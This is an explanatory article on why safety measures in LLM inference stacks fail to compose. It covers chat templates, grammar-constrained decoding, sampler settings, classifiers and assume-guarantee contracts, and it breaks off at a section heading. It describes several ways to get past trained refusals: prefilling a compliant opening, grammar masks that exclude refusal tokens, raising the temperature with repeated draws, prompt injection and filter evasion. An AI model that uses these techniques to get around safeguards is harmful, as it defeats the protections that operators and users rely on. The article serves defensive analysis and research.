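# Safety properties that fail to compose across the layers of an inference stack

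## How an inference stack produces a reply, and where safety measures sit

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Other software has to prepare the text, pick a next piece, append it, run the model again until the reply is complete, and then pass the reply to a person or a program. The *inference stack* is everything that turns a request into a delivered reply or action, from assembling the prompt to the final check. A *layer* is one part of the stack that someone can change on its own, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the sampler that picks each next piece, or a classifier that screens the result.

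Nearly all of these layers contain safety measures. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, sort attacks and defenses by the stage at which they arise, from training data to maintenance, and observe that defenses aimed at single points rarely compose. Part of the difficulty is that the work is divided among a model developer that trains the weights, a hosting provider that runs them, an application builder that wraps them in a product, and a user who types the request. One company can fill several of these roles, but separate organizations often fill them, and none of them necessarily tests the whole stack.

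### From request to delivered reply

When a customer asks a shop's assistant where a parcel is, the application gathers several pieces of text: the *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's text), the earlier turns of the conversation, the new question, and a shipping record from the shop's database. A small program, the *chat template*, joins them into one text and marks the source of each part. The markers range from plain prefixes such as "User:" to special symbols that the next stage treats as indivisible, according to *LLMON* (2026), a proposal for a markup language for models. The obvious place for a safety rule at this step is the system prompt, which the application builder writes. The template usually comes from the model developer along with the weights, but whoever hosts an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can replace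 the template.

Since everything ends up in one text, the model has only the markers and its training to tell instructions from data. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in data that the model reads, such as the shipping record, and the model follows them as if the user or operator had given them.

The tokenizer then cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. In an example from the software company Modular, GPT-5's tokenizer turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." into ten tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. As a modest but useful safety measure at this stage, the software can ensure that nothing a user types becomes one of the special role markers. The model developer fixes the vocabulary, and the hosting provider runs the code that applies it.

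Now the model itself runs. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traces this part of the process through vLLM, an open-source serving program, as its code stood in August 2025. The program runs the model once over the whole prompt and then once more for every new token. To avoid repeating work it keeps a *KV cache*: stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the model consults instead of recomputing them. vLLM stores these results in blocks of 16 tokens and, by default, reuses blocks when two requests begin with the same text, as all requests to the shop's assistant do. A host that wants to keep its customers' caches apart can attach an extra value to a request, so that only requests with the same value share blocks. (Serving engineers call the pass over the prompt "prefill". In safety research a *prefill* is something else: fixing the first tokens of the model's reply before it generates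 the rest, which some interfaces let the caller do.)

The best-known safety measure is in the weights. In safety training, which the developer controls, the model learns to give a *refusal*, a reply that declines a harmful request. A *jailbreak* is an input or setting that a user chooses to obtain a reply the model should refuse. Natanzi and Tang distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection but note that the two overlap. An attacker may use an injection to jailbreak the model, but may also use one to leak data or misuse a tool, with no forbidden text in the reply. The developer does not fully control how the weights run. The host may apply *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, so the model that computes the reply differs slightly numerically from the one the developer trained.

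Each run of the model yields *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability of drawing it, the sum runs over all tokens $j$ that could come next, and $T > 0$ is the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the sampler always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

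Suppose that after a harmful request only three tokens are in play: "I", which would open a refusal, with a logit of 4; "Sure", with 2; and an opening brace, which would begin a data record, with 1. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Setting | "I" | "Sure" | "{" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| T = 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| T = 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| T = 1, with every token except "{" blocked | 0% | 0% | 100% |

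The last row is the work of a grammar engine. *Grammar-constrained decoding* blocks every next token that would break a given format, such as a JSON schema (a description of the fields that a data record must have) or a programming language. The engine tracks the reply's position in the format, marks each token in the vocabulary as permitted or forbidden, and sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a probability of exactly zero. In Gordic's toy example, the format permits only the words "Positive" and "Negative", spelled one letter per token. The engine permits only "P" and "N" at the start, and only "o" after a "P".

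A builder can use such a mask for safety, for example to limit a reply to a short list of harmless options. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) notes that most earlier safety research on the technique treated it as a defense. The host runs the engine, but whoever calls the interface supplies the grammar. The caller is normally the application builder, or the user where the host sells access directly to the public.

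The position of this layer varies with the hardware. On graphics processors, vLLM applies the mask in a separate step between the model's computation and the sampler. AWS explains that on its Trainium chips, the sampling for forced formats happens inside the compiled program, which returns only the chosen token, so no outside step can reach the logits. A host that wants to add a safety measure at the logits therefore has to build it differently for each kind of chip.

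The sampler draws one token from the probability that remains. Besides temperature, it usually offers cut-offs. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. These settings visibly affect the text. In an illustration from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model continues "Once upon a time" with a wise and just king at temperature 0.3, and with rivers that run backwards at 1.0. *Serve Programs, Not Prompts* (2025) reports that serving systems typically give their customers these few settings and no deeper access to the sampling loop. The host can limit the range of the settings as a safety measure, and the builder or the user chooses within that range. The system keeps running the model, applying the mask and drawing a token until the model produces its end token, the reply reaches a length limit, or a stop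 phrase appears.

Classifiers, which are separate models that judge whether a text breaks a policy, can inspect the traffic before, during and after this loop. One kind, the *exchange classifier*, judges the reply together with the prompt that produced it. The host usually runs the classifiers, and a builder can add more. The builder sees their effect only indirectly. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, lists three events that one interface reports differently: a classifier cuts off a reply in progress, an input check rejects the request with an error code, or the model writes a refusal as ordinary text. The classifier's stop arrives as a technically successful response, so a builder who monitors only error rates will miss it. Anthropic also recommends that builders automatically retry refused requests on another Claude model. If they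 do, the reply the user gets also depends on the second model's training.

Finally, the application acts on the reply. It may show the text to the customer or execute a command in the text, such as one to issue a refund. Permission checks, sandboxes and requests for human approval sit here, in ordinary software that the application builder controls. How much harm a reply can do depends heavily on this layer. Natanzi and Tang note that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

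### Who controls which layer

The same model can reach its users through many different stacks. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 providers that each offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, a Chinese open-weight family, in the last quarter of 2025. Such providers differ in quantization, context length and safety wrappers as well as in price and speed. (The study comes from the company behind AI Ping, a service that measures and routes calls to such providers, which has an interest in the finding that providers differ.)

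Closed models can also reach users through companies other than their developers. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* documents how Google's customers can force Anthropic's models to use a given output format. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own interface does not. A safety test on one of these two services therefore covers a different system from the one the other service runs, even though the model name is the same.

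Outsiders can rarely tell which system they are using. Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models and of seven hosting providers. Seven of the nine companies published quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and some of its reported figures came from other internal versions. None of the nine offered a way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind a given reply were the ones evaluated. Among the hosts, only Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it ran each model. A single rater assigned the scores, and a co-author audited the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not show that the deployed system differs from the evaluated one. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government platform that collects people's preferences between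 models. The platform's team cannot verify whether a closed model's reply passed through extra processing or routing, and it cannot always see or control how heavily a host has quantized an open model.

### A tested model, a tested format and an untested pair

Testers usually measure a defense by its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the system gives harmful content. If 200 harmful requests produce 14 harmful replies, the rate is 7%. The attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither harmful nor a refusal, such as nonsense. The measured rate applies only to the configuration that the testers used.

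Suppose a developer measures a low attack success rate for a model that answers in free text. A software company then serves the model with a grammar engine that forces every reply into a JSON schema whose only fields are a title, a list of materials and a list of steps. Grammar engines have also done well in their own tests. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models produced replies that fitted the required schema between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time when unconstrained, and 100% of the time with either of two grammar engines. But the company's schema has no field for a refusal, and a forced format can stop a model from giving refusals that it gives in free text. Nobody has tested the model and the grammar engine together on the harmful requests.

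This situation is ordinary because hosts add layers to models already in service. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic introduced forced formats for two existing Claude models in November 2025 and for a third that December, and by February 2026 they were also available through Amazon's cloud. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let the model refuse even when a format is forced. Anthropic gives the refusal precedence over the schema, and OpenAI returns it in a separate field. When a builder sets a format at Anthropic, the platform also adds its own text to the system prompt, which changes a second layer.

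Anyone who vouches for such a system must answer three separate questions: does each layer work alone, do the layers work together, and do they still work together after a change? The schema test checks only whether a single layer works alone. Such a result supports at most a *contract*, which states what a layer guarantees if its stated assumptions hold.

Finding out whether layers work together requires testing them in combination. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, comparing models with no additions, with a safety-oriented system prompt, with a safety-oriented chat template, and with both. With both, refusals of malicious prompts rose by 12.5% on average over the bare model, and no model refused any of the harmless prompts. The two measures combined well here, but they are similar, since both work by changing the text that the model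 reads.

A good result for the whole stack can stop holding even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made in March and April 2026 to the software around its models, which lowered the quality of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, changed how old reasoning was cached, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. The caching change had a bug that deleted old reasoning on every turn instead of once, and the bug passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm from the prompt line, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Faults can also start lower in the stack. InfoQ (2025) describes three earlier bugs in infrastructure, routing and compilation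 that degraded the replies of Claude, which runs on three hardware platforms. These incidents all concerned quality and are not evidence that refusals weakened, but they show that a developer with full access to its own stack can miss the effect of a small change for weeks.

Changing the serving stack does not always change a model's behavior. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attaching an image to a request shifts a model's refusals, reports a test of the same gemma-3-12b-it weights, from Google, on two serving stacks. The estimated differences between the stacks, including their margins of error, all lay between −8.0 and +5.1 percentage points. However, attaching an image shifted this model's refusals by only about 7 points, compared with 23 to 54 for the hosted models in the study, so there was little effect for a change of stack to alter.

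## Writing down what each layer guarantees and what it assumes

Engineers who design software-controlled machinery often write a contract for each component, which states an assumption about everything around the component and a guarantee that the component provides whenever the assumption holds. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write such contracts for agents, which are models that act through software tools. One of their example contracts guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorization data.

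A component satisfies the contract (A, G) if every run it can produce either meets the guarantee G or falls outside the assumption A. If the policy service returns the wrong limit, an agent that pays out too much has not broken its contract, because the contract does not cover that run. Xiao and colleagues' monitor therefore reports failed assumptions and violated guarantees as different events. After an incident, a failed assumption means the surrounding layers need repair, while a violated guarantee means the layer itself does.

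A stack is sound only if something supplies every assumption. Write $A_i$ and $G_i$ for the assumptions and guarantee of layer i, and E for whatever the operator can ensure about the world outside the stack. Then the following must hold for every layer:

$$E \wedge \bigwedge_{j \neq i} G_j \;\Rightarrow\; A_i$$

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives the rule for merging two contracts, (A, G) and (A′, G′). The merged guarantee is that A implies G and A′ implies G′. As long as neither layer breaks its contract, the merged assumption is that both A and A′ hold. If G′ implies part of A, the surroundings need to satisfy only the rest.

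This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because layers can depend on each other in a circle. As Abadi and Lamport observed in *Composing Specifications* (1990), each component has to behave correctly only while its surroundings do, and those surroundings include all the other components. Suppose a model issues only permitted commands as long as its tools return no planted instructions, and the tools return no planted instructions as long as the model issues only permitted commands, since permitted commands fetch only trusted pages. A session in which the model issues a forbidden command and the tools return planted instructions satisfies both contracts, because the assumption in each one is false.

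According to *A Logical View of Composition*, circular reasoning of this kind is unsound in general. Under further conditions, it is sound for *safety properties* in the technical sense. If a run violates such a property, it does so at a definite point, and nothing later in the run can repair the violation. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport require a guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than its assumption, which turns the circle into a sequence. The model's first command is permitted because no tool has returned anything yet. The first result is therefore clean, so the second command is permitted, and so on.

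### A contract for a trained refusal

The table sets out a complete contract for the refusals of an invented model, with invented numbers.

| Part | Content | Who can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Weights, version 3.1, with a checksum | |
| Guarantee | At most 2% of replies to harmful requests contain harmful content, according to a named grader (measured: 10 of 1,000, 95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%) | |
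| Requests | Requests resemble the test set, which includes known jailbreaks | User |
| Template | The host runs the developer's chat template unchanged, and user text cannot produce role markers | Host |
| Precision | The host stores weights and KV cache at 16 bits | Host |
| Sampling | Temperature is between 0 and 1, nothing else alters the logits, the model writes its own first token, and the user gets one reply per request | Host, builder or user |
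| Output forms | An ordinary refusal is possible at the start of every reply, and the application delivers it | Builder |
| If an assumption fails | The 2% figure no longer applies until someone tests the new configuration | |

Each assumption is specific enough to check without repeating the attack tests. An engineer can compare a template with the original file or read the precision from the server's configuration, but an assumption of "normal use" would be too vague to check.

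The assumptions follow from how the model produces a refusal. It learned to refuse in texts with particular role markers, which a different template removes. Lower precision shifts the logits slightly, which can change which opening the model picks when a refusal and a compliant reply have similar scores. As in the earlier example with three possible tokens, a higher temperature makes a compliant opening more likely, and a grammar mask can rule out a refusal's first token.

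Adding the grammar engine from the earlier example contradicts the assumption about output forms, because the engine guarantees that every reply fits a schema with no refusal field. The model could still write a refusal into another field, but the developer never tested that form. Anyone who compares the two contracts can find the conflict before sending a harmful request. The builder can then add a refusal field or have the application accept refusals outside the schema.

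Unlike the other assumptions, the one about requests is not guaranteed by any layer. Users choose what to type, and attackers look for requests unlike those in the test set. The developer can widen the test set but cannot guarantee that it covers new jailbreaks.

A rate in a contract also needs a clear denominator. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, counts a run as satisfying a contract if the assumption implies the guarantee in that run, so runs that break the assumption count as successes. Suppose a contract assumes an unaltered template and guarantees a harmless reply. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 300 pass through an altered template and all produce harmful replies, while 14 of the other 700 do. Then 98.6% of runs satisfy the contract, and 98% of the runs that met the assumption were harmless, but only 68.6% of all runs were harmless. An operator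 needs to know how often the assumptions hold and how the layer performs when they do.

### Secure parts that leak together

Sound parts can make an unsound whole even when their assumptions are met. Researchers who designed computers for classified data found components that each had a security property that the system lacked once they were connected.

The property was *noninterference*, which requires that the actions of users with secret access have no effect on what users with only public access can observe. In a deterministic system, deleting every secret input from a run must leave the public outputs unchanged. For systems whose behavior can vary between runs, a weaker version called deducibility security requires that any public observation be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

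McCullough examined the problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996), which he later co-wrote with Brackin, Foley and colleagues, gives a simple counterexample with two machines. Machine A receives and sends secret messages, then emits a public signal, "stop". It then publicly outputs "odd" or "even", depending on how many secret messages it handled before the signal. Alone, A reveals nothing about its secret inputs, because whenever an outside message switches the count between odd and even, A may always send one more secret message to switch it back. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

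Suppose the machines are connected so that each one's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, and A's stop signal goes to B. Both machines count every message that passes between them. If no secret message arrives from outside, their counts are equal and their public outputs match. If three messages pass between them and A also receives one from outside, A counts four and outputs "even", while B counts three and outputs "odd". A public observer can tell from the mismatch that a secret message came in.

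*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why the usual theory of composition does not cover this case. A *trace* is the record of one run. Many properties, such as "no refund exceeds the approved limit", can be checked on each trace separately, and a system has the property if all its traces pass. Connecting a component to others restricts the runs it can take part in, because its inputs must now match their outputs. If every trace passed before, the remaining ones still pass.

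Noninterference, however, requires other traces to exist, because the public observer learns nothing only if the same public outputs could have occurred with different secret inputs. Removing traces can therefore destroy the property. McLean points out that a system capable of every possible trace leaks nothing, yet a subset of its traces describes a system that copies each secret input to a public output one step later. In the odd-and-even example, the connection removes the runs in which A alone corrects its count, because B now counts the correcting message too.

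Feedback causes the failure. McLean showed that the version of noninterference in McCullough's work still holds when one system only sends output to another, but can fail when the second also sends output back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) likewise proved that noninterference composes without feedback. In one of McLean's calculations, two components that each leak nothing form a system that leaks about 0.17 bits per symbol when connected with feedback.

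An inference stack has feedback wherever output returns as input, for example when an agent reads the results of its own commands. These theorems concern information leaks, so they do not predict that a refusal will fail in a loop. They matter more directly to a host that serves many customers, because "No customer's requests affect what another customer can observe" is an information-flow property that a shared KV cache can violate. Reusing stored results makes a reply start sooner, which can reveal that someone recently sent the same opening text. A tester cannot detect this leak by reading the replies one at a time.

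The researchers responded by requiring more of each component. *Restrictiveness* requires a machine to respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. Machine B fails this requirement because a secret message just before "stop" changes its answer. Brackin and colleagues prove that restrictive machines remain restrictive when connected. McLean's alternative, separability, is simpler and also holds when machines are connected in a feedback loop, but it suits only systems in which public events cannot affect secret ones.

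### Different readings, and the check at the end

Two layers can also read the same bytes differently, which is called a *parser differential*. Suppose a refund command contains the field "amount" twice, first with the value 20 and then with 2,000. A permission check that keeps the first value approves the command, and payment software that keeps the last value pays out 2,000. Each parser can pass its own tests. The designers assumed that the payment software would act on the same value that the check approved, but people rarely write that assumption down.

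Ordinary language leaves even more room for such differences. Natanzi and Tang describe attackers who change the formatting, script, Unicode characters or word boundaries of a text so that it passes a filter while keeping its meaning. The classifier and the model may also receive different text. Natanzi and Tang's recommended defenses include normalization, which converts variants of a text into one standard form. But if only the filter uses the normalized copy, the filter and the model again read different versions. For structured commands, a builder can avoid the problem by parsing once, rejecting duplicate fields, and passing on the parsed values instead of the original text.

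*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a failure at M.I.T. that also began with an unstated assumption. A network there used a checksum, a short number computed from the data, to detect errors on each hop between gateway computers. Application programmers knew about the checksum and assumed the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data while a gateway held it in memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a byte pair about once in every million bytes. Over time, this corrupted an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. The network guaranteed correct transmission between gateways, but the programmers assumed correct delivery from end to end.

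As a remedy, Saltzer and colleagues propose checking the file after the transfer. The receiving program reads the file back from disk, computes a checksum, and has it compared with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. This check covers the disks, memory, network and software, and it is necessary however reliable the network becomes. They argue more generally that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the knowledge of the application at the end points. Lower layers can still improve performance. If a network independently loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole only 37% of the time, so some repair inside the network saves many retries.

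In an inference stack, the end is the point where a reply takes effect, such as a customer's screen or the server that executes a command. A check at that point covers faults in the template, the sampler and the grammar engine together. The comparison with file transfer is limited, however, because a good checksum misses almost nothing, whereas a harm classifier misses some harmful replies, and a user can keep trying until one gets through. Earlier layers therefore affect safety as well as performance. If the final classifier misses a tenth of the harmful replies it receives, halving the number it receives also halves the number delivered, provided the remaining ones are no harder to detect. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule".

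### Safe capabilities that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) studies failures that arise when agents combine their capabilities. Its model consists of capabilities and rules. Under each rule, an agent with every capability in one set gains those in another. The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything an agent can reach from that set by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

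The counterexample needs only three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule: $u_1$ and $u_2$ together yield f. Then:

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

Each set is safe alone, but their union is not. For example, $u_1$ could be reading customer records, $u_2$ sending email to any address, and $f$ sending customer records to strangers. The failure requires a rule with at least two prerequisites, because if every rule has only one, anything the union can reach is also reachable from at least one of the sets alone.

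Spera concedes that the mathematical observation is not new. Researchers already knew of the same effect in logic programming and in Petri nets, a model of concurrent processes, and security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Spera claims novelty for applying the observation to AI agents.

Spera analyzed 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found joint prerequisites in 42.6% of them (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in the first benchmark and 36.5% in the second. In the first, an automated rule inferred the dependencies, and human annotators checked only a tenth of the sample. Replication on two further datasets was still pending. Many of these dependencies are harmless, such as needing both flight and hotel searches before comparing the price of a trip, so the 42.6% does not measure how often combining capabilities is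 dangerous.

Every subset of a safe set is safe in this model, so an operator can list the minimal unsafe sets and reject any combination that contains one. Under Spera's definitions, one can quickly check whether a set is a minimal unsafe set by computing its closure, then computing it again with each member removed. This conflicts with Spera's statement that the check is coNP-complete, which would make it impractical for large systems. Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is the slow part, because there can be exponentially many.

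The theorem applies directly to an agent's tools and permissions, but only by analogy to the layers of a stack. In the theorem's model, adding a capability never puts another out of reach, whereas adding a classifier to a stack can block replies that the language model would otherwise deliver. A sampler changes how likely a reply is, which the theorem does not represent. The habit of looking for failures with two prerequisites does carry over. A schema without a refusal field does no harm when every request is harmless, and a harmful request may get a refusal in free text, but a harmful request under that schema can produce a harmful reply.

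Spera also concludes that checking components individually can give no formal guarantee about the whole system. That is true if each component is checked in isolation, but contracts can give such a guarantee if the other layers demonstrably satisfy the contracts' assumptions. A property that survives composition, such as restrictiveness, can also give one.

### Exact, statistical and meaning-dependent properties

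The value of a guarantee depends on how it can be checked. A program can decide some properties exactly, such as whether a reply is valid JSON, whether a tool's name is on the permitted list, or whether an approval came before a refund. The monitor by Xiao and colleagues uses only tests of this kind, such as whether an argument matches a pattern or how many times the agent has called a tool. It compiles each contract into a small state machine and can check calls before they run. It uses no language model, so the same record always gets the same verdict.

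Exact checks have limits too. If a contract requires that every complaint eventually get an answer, the monitor cannot confirm a violation before the session ends, because an answer could still come. The check also covers only the written condition, so a refund can be below the limit and still go to the wrong person.

A limit on the rate of harmful replies, such as "at most 2%", is a statistical property, so no single reply can violate it. Estimating the rate requires a sample from a stated population, and the estimate has a margin of error. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose chains of contracts in which each layer's guarantee holds with some probability and serves as the next layer's assumption. They note that the structure of the contracts survives a change of model, but the probabilities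 must be estimated again from fresh runs. The usual error bounds also assume independent samples, whereas each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones. The work is a position paper, and its numerical example uses illustrative figures.

Other properties depend on meaning, such as whether a reply would help someone cause harm or whether an email reveals a secret in other words. A person or another model has to judge these, and both make mistakes. Suppose that 2% of replies are harmful, and that a grader flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 2.8%, and about a third of the flagged replies are harmless. The refusal contract above names its grader because a new grader can change the measured rate even if the model stays the same.

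A contract can often split a property that depends on meaning into parts that are easier to check. For example, "the assistant never reveals a customer's address to the wrong person" could become two guarantees. The first would be an exact guarantee that the assistant sends email only to approved recipients. The second would be a statistical guarantee, with a named grader, about how often those emails contain another customer's address.

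## Relying on trained refusals: what the weights assume about sampling

The refusal contract above assumes a temperature between 0 and 1, a first token that the model writes itself, and one reply per request. It needs these assumptions because safety training does not give the model a rule. Training adjusts the weights so that refusals become likely after a harmful request and harmful replies become unlikely. The weights assign a probability to every possible reply y to a prompt x by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

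$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The softmax gives every token with a finite logit a nonzero probability, so a harmful reply keeps some probability unless another layer blocks one of its tokens. How often such a reply appears also depends on the sampler.

### Refusal depends on the first few tokens

A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so training can make a harmful reply improbable by lowering only the probability of its opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training largely does this. When Meta's safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat was given 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then started each reply from the base model, which has no safety training, with a refusal phrase.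 The most effective phrase reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text rarely follows "I apologize, but I cannot" with the thing refused, so even a model without safety training usually completes the refusal.

To find where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to the safety-trained and base versions and compared their predictions for each next token. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ:

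$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, $h_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the two $\pi$ terms are the models' probabilities. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts its continuation much as the base model does.

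Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies almost never write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalizes what would follow one.

Prefill replaces the opening tokens of the reply, the part that training changed most. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from near zero to 42.1%, and with forty tokens it was 57.0%. The request and the weights stayed the same, and only the assumption that the model writes its own first token no longer held.

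### Training models to recover

As a remedy, the same team trained the model to refuse partway through a harmful reply. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training draws the refusal came at the start, and in the other half it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own original answers.

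| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement against prefill is large, but the tested prefills were of a kind covered in training, and all were shorter than the training's 100-token limit. The optimized text, which pushes the model toward a compliant opening without forcing it, still succeeded in nearly a fifth of cases.

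Two later works pursue the same aim in different ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents the training examples in stages. At token positions 20 to 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under a standard method, and the models also resisted prefill better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) works while the model is running. It inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a reply and reads the model's internal state there. A simple linear classifier separated harmful from harmless replies far better at those markers than at the last generated token, and the separation improved as the reply grew longer. So a model that is continuing a harmful reply can still carry a usable internal signal that the reply is harmful. A host can read that signal because it has access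 to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model lack.

### Which providers allow prefill

An operator can also keep the assumption true by refusing prefill at the interface. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefill for skipping preambles and enforcing formats such as JSON. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support prefill, and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, return an error for it. Those entries give no reason for the change, so it may be unrelated to safety. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the same error for the September 2026 models and tells builders to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

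Several other providers allow prefill:

- DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers it as a beta feature, and the caller can also supply the reasoning text that comes before the reply.
- Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* documents it for a Qwen model.
- Huawei Cloud supports it for DeepSeek models that it hosts, in documentation updated in August 2026.
- Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* recommends it for closer control of replies, and even names "Anti-Jailbreaking" as a use in its title.

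Mistral's last use is plausible given the experiment with base models, since a builder can set a cautious opening as easily as an attacker can set a compliant one. The effect depends on who fills the field. A builder who calls one of these services can keep the assumption true by never passing user text into the prefill. Someone who runs open weights on their own machine can prefill whatever they like, so a contract for open weights can guarantee little about refusals under prefill unless the developer has tested them.

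### Temperature, cut-offs and repeated draws

Even when the model writes its own first token, the sampler affects which one it writes. Suppose only two openings are possible after a harmful request, one refusing and one complying, and the refusing one has a logit that is higher by g. The softmax then gives the complying one a probability of

$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g/T}}$$

If each draw complies with probability q, the chance of at least one compliance in n independent draws is $1-(1-q)^n$. For a gap of 3, the two formulas give:

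| Temperature | One draw | At least once in 10 draws | At least once in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 21.9% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 38.5% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 86.7% | over 99.9% |

Cut-offs can turn these gradual changes into abrupt ones. At temperature 1, the refusing opening has a probability of 95.3%, so a top-p cut-off of 0.9 keeps only that opening and the model always refuses. At temperature 2, its probability falls to 81.8%, so the cut-off keeps both openings and compliance jumps from zero to 18.2%.

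Repeated draws matter even for a model that refuses very reliably. If it refuses a request 99% of the time, 100 draws have a 63% chance of producing at least one compliance. A user can do this without any skill by clicking a button that regenerates the reply.

The 63% applies to a request that has a 1% chance of a harmful reply on every draw. A 99% average refusal rate over many requests doesn't imply that each request has that chance. A model that always refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests and always answers the other 10 also averages 99%, but 100 draws per request would yield harmful replies to only those 10. If all 1,000 requests had a 1% chance on every draw, about 634 would yield at least one harmful reply. Testing each request with a single draw cannot distinguish these two models.

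Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the sampling settings could itself be an attack. The attacker sends the same harmful request under many temperatures and cut-offs, so the method combines changed settings with repeated draws. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded for 54.9% of the requests in their own benchmark and 84.3% of those in the benchmark from the original work. These figures are for an early generation of open models. Recovery training cut them to 11.3% and 1.0% respectively, as the earlier table shows.

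### How often refusals flip in practice

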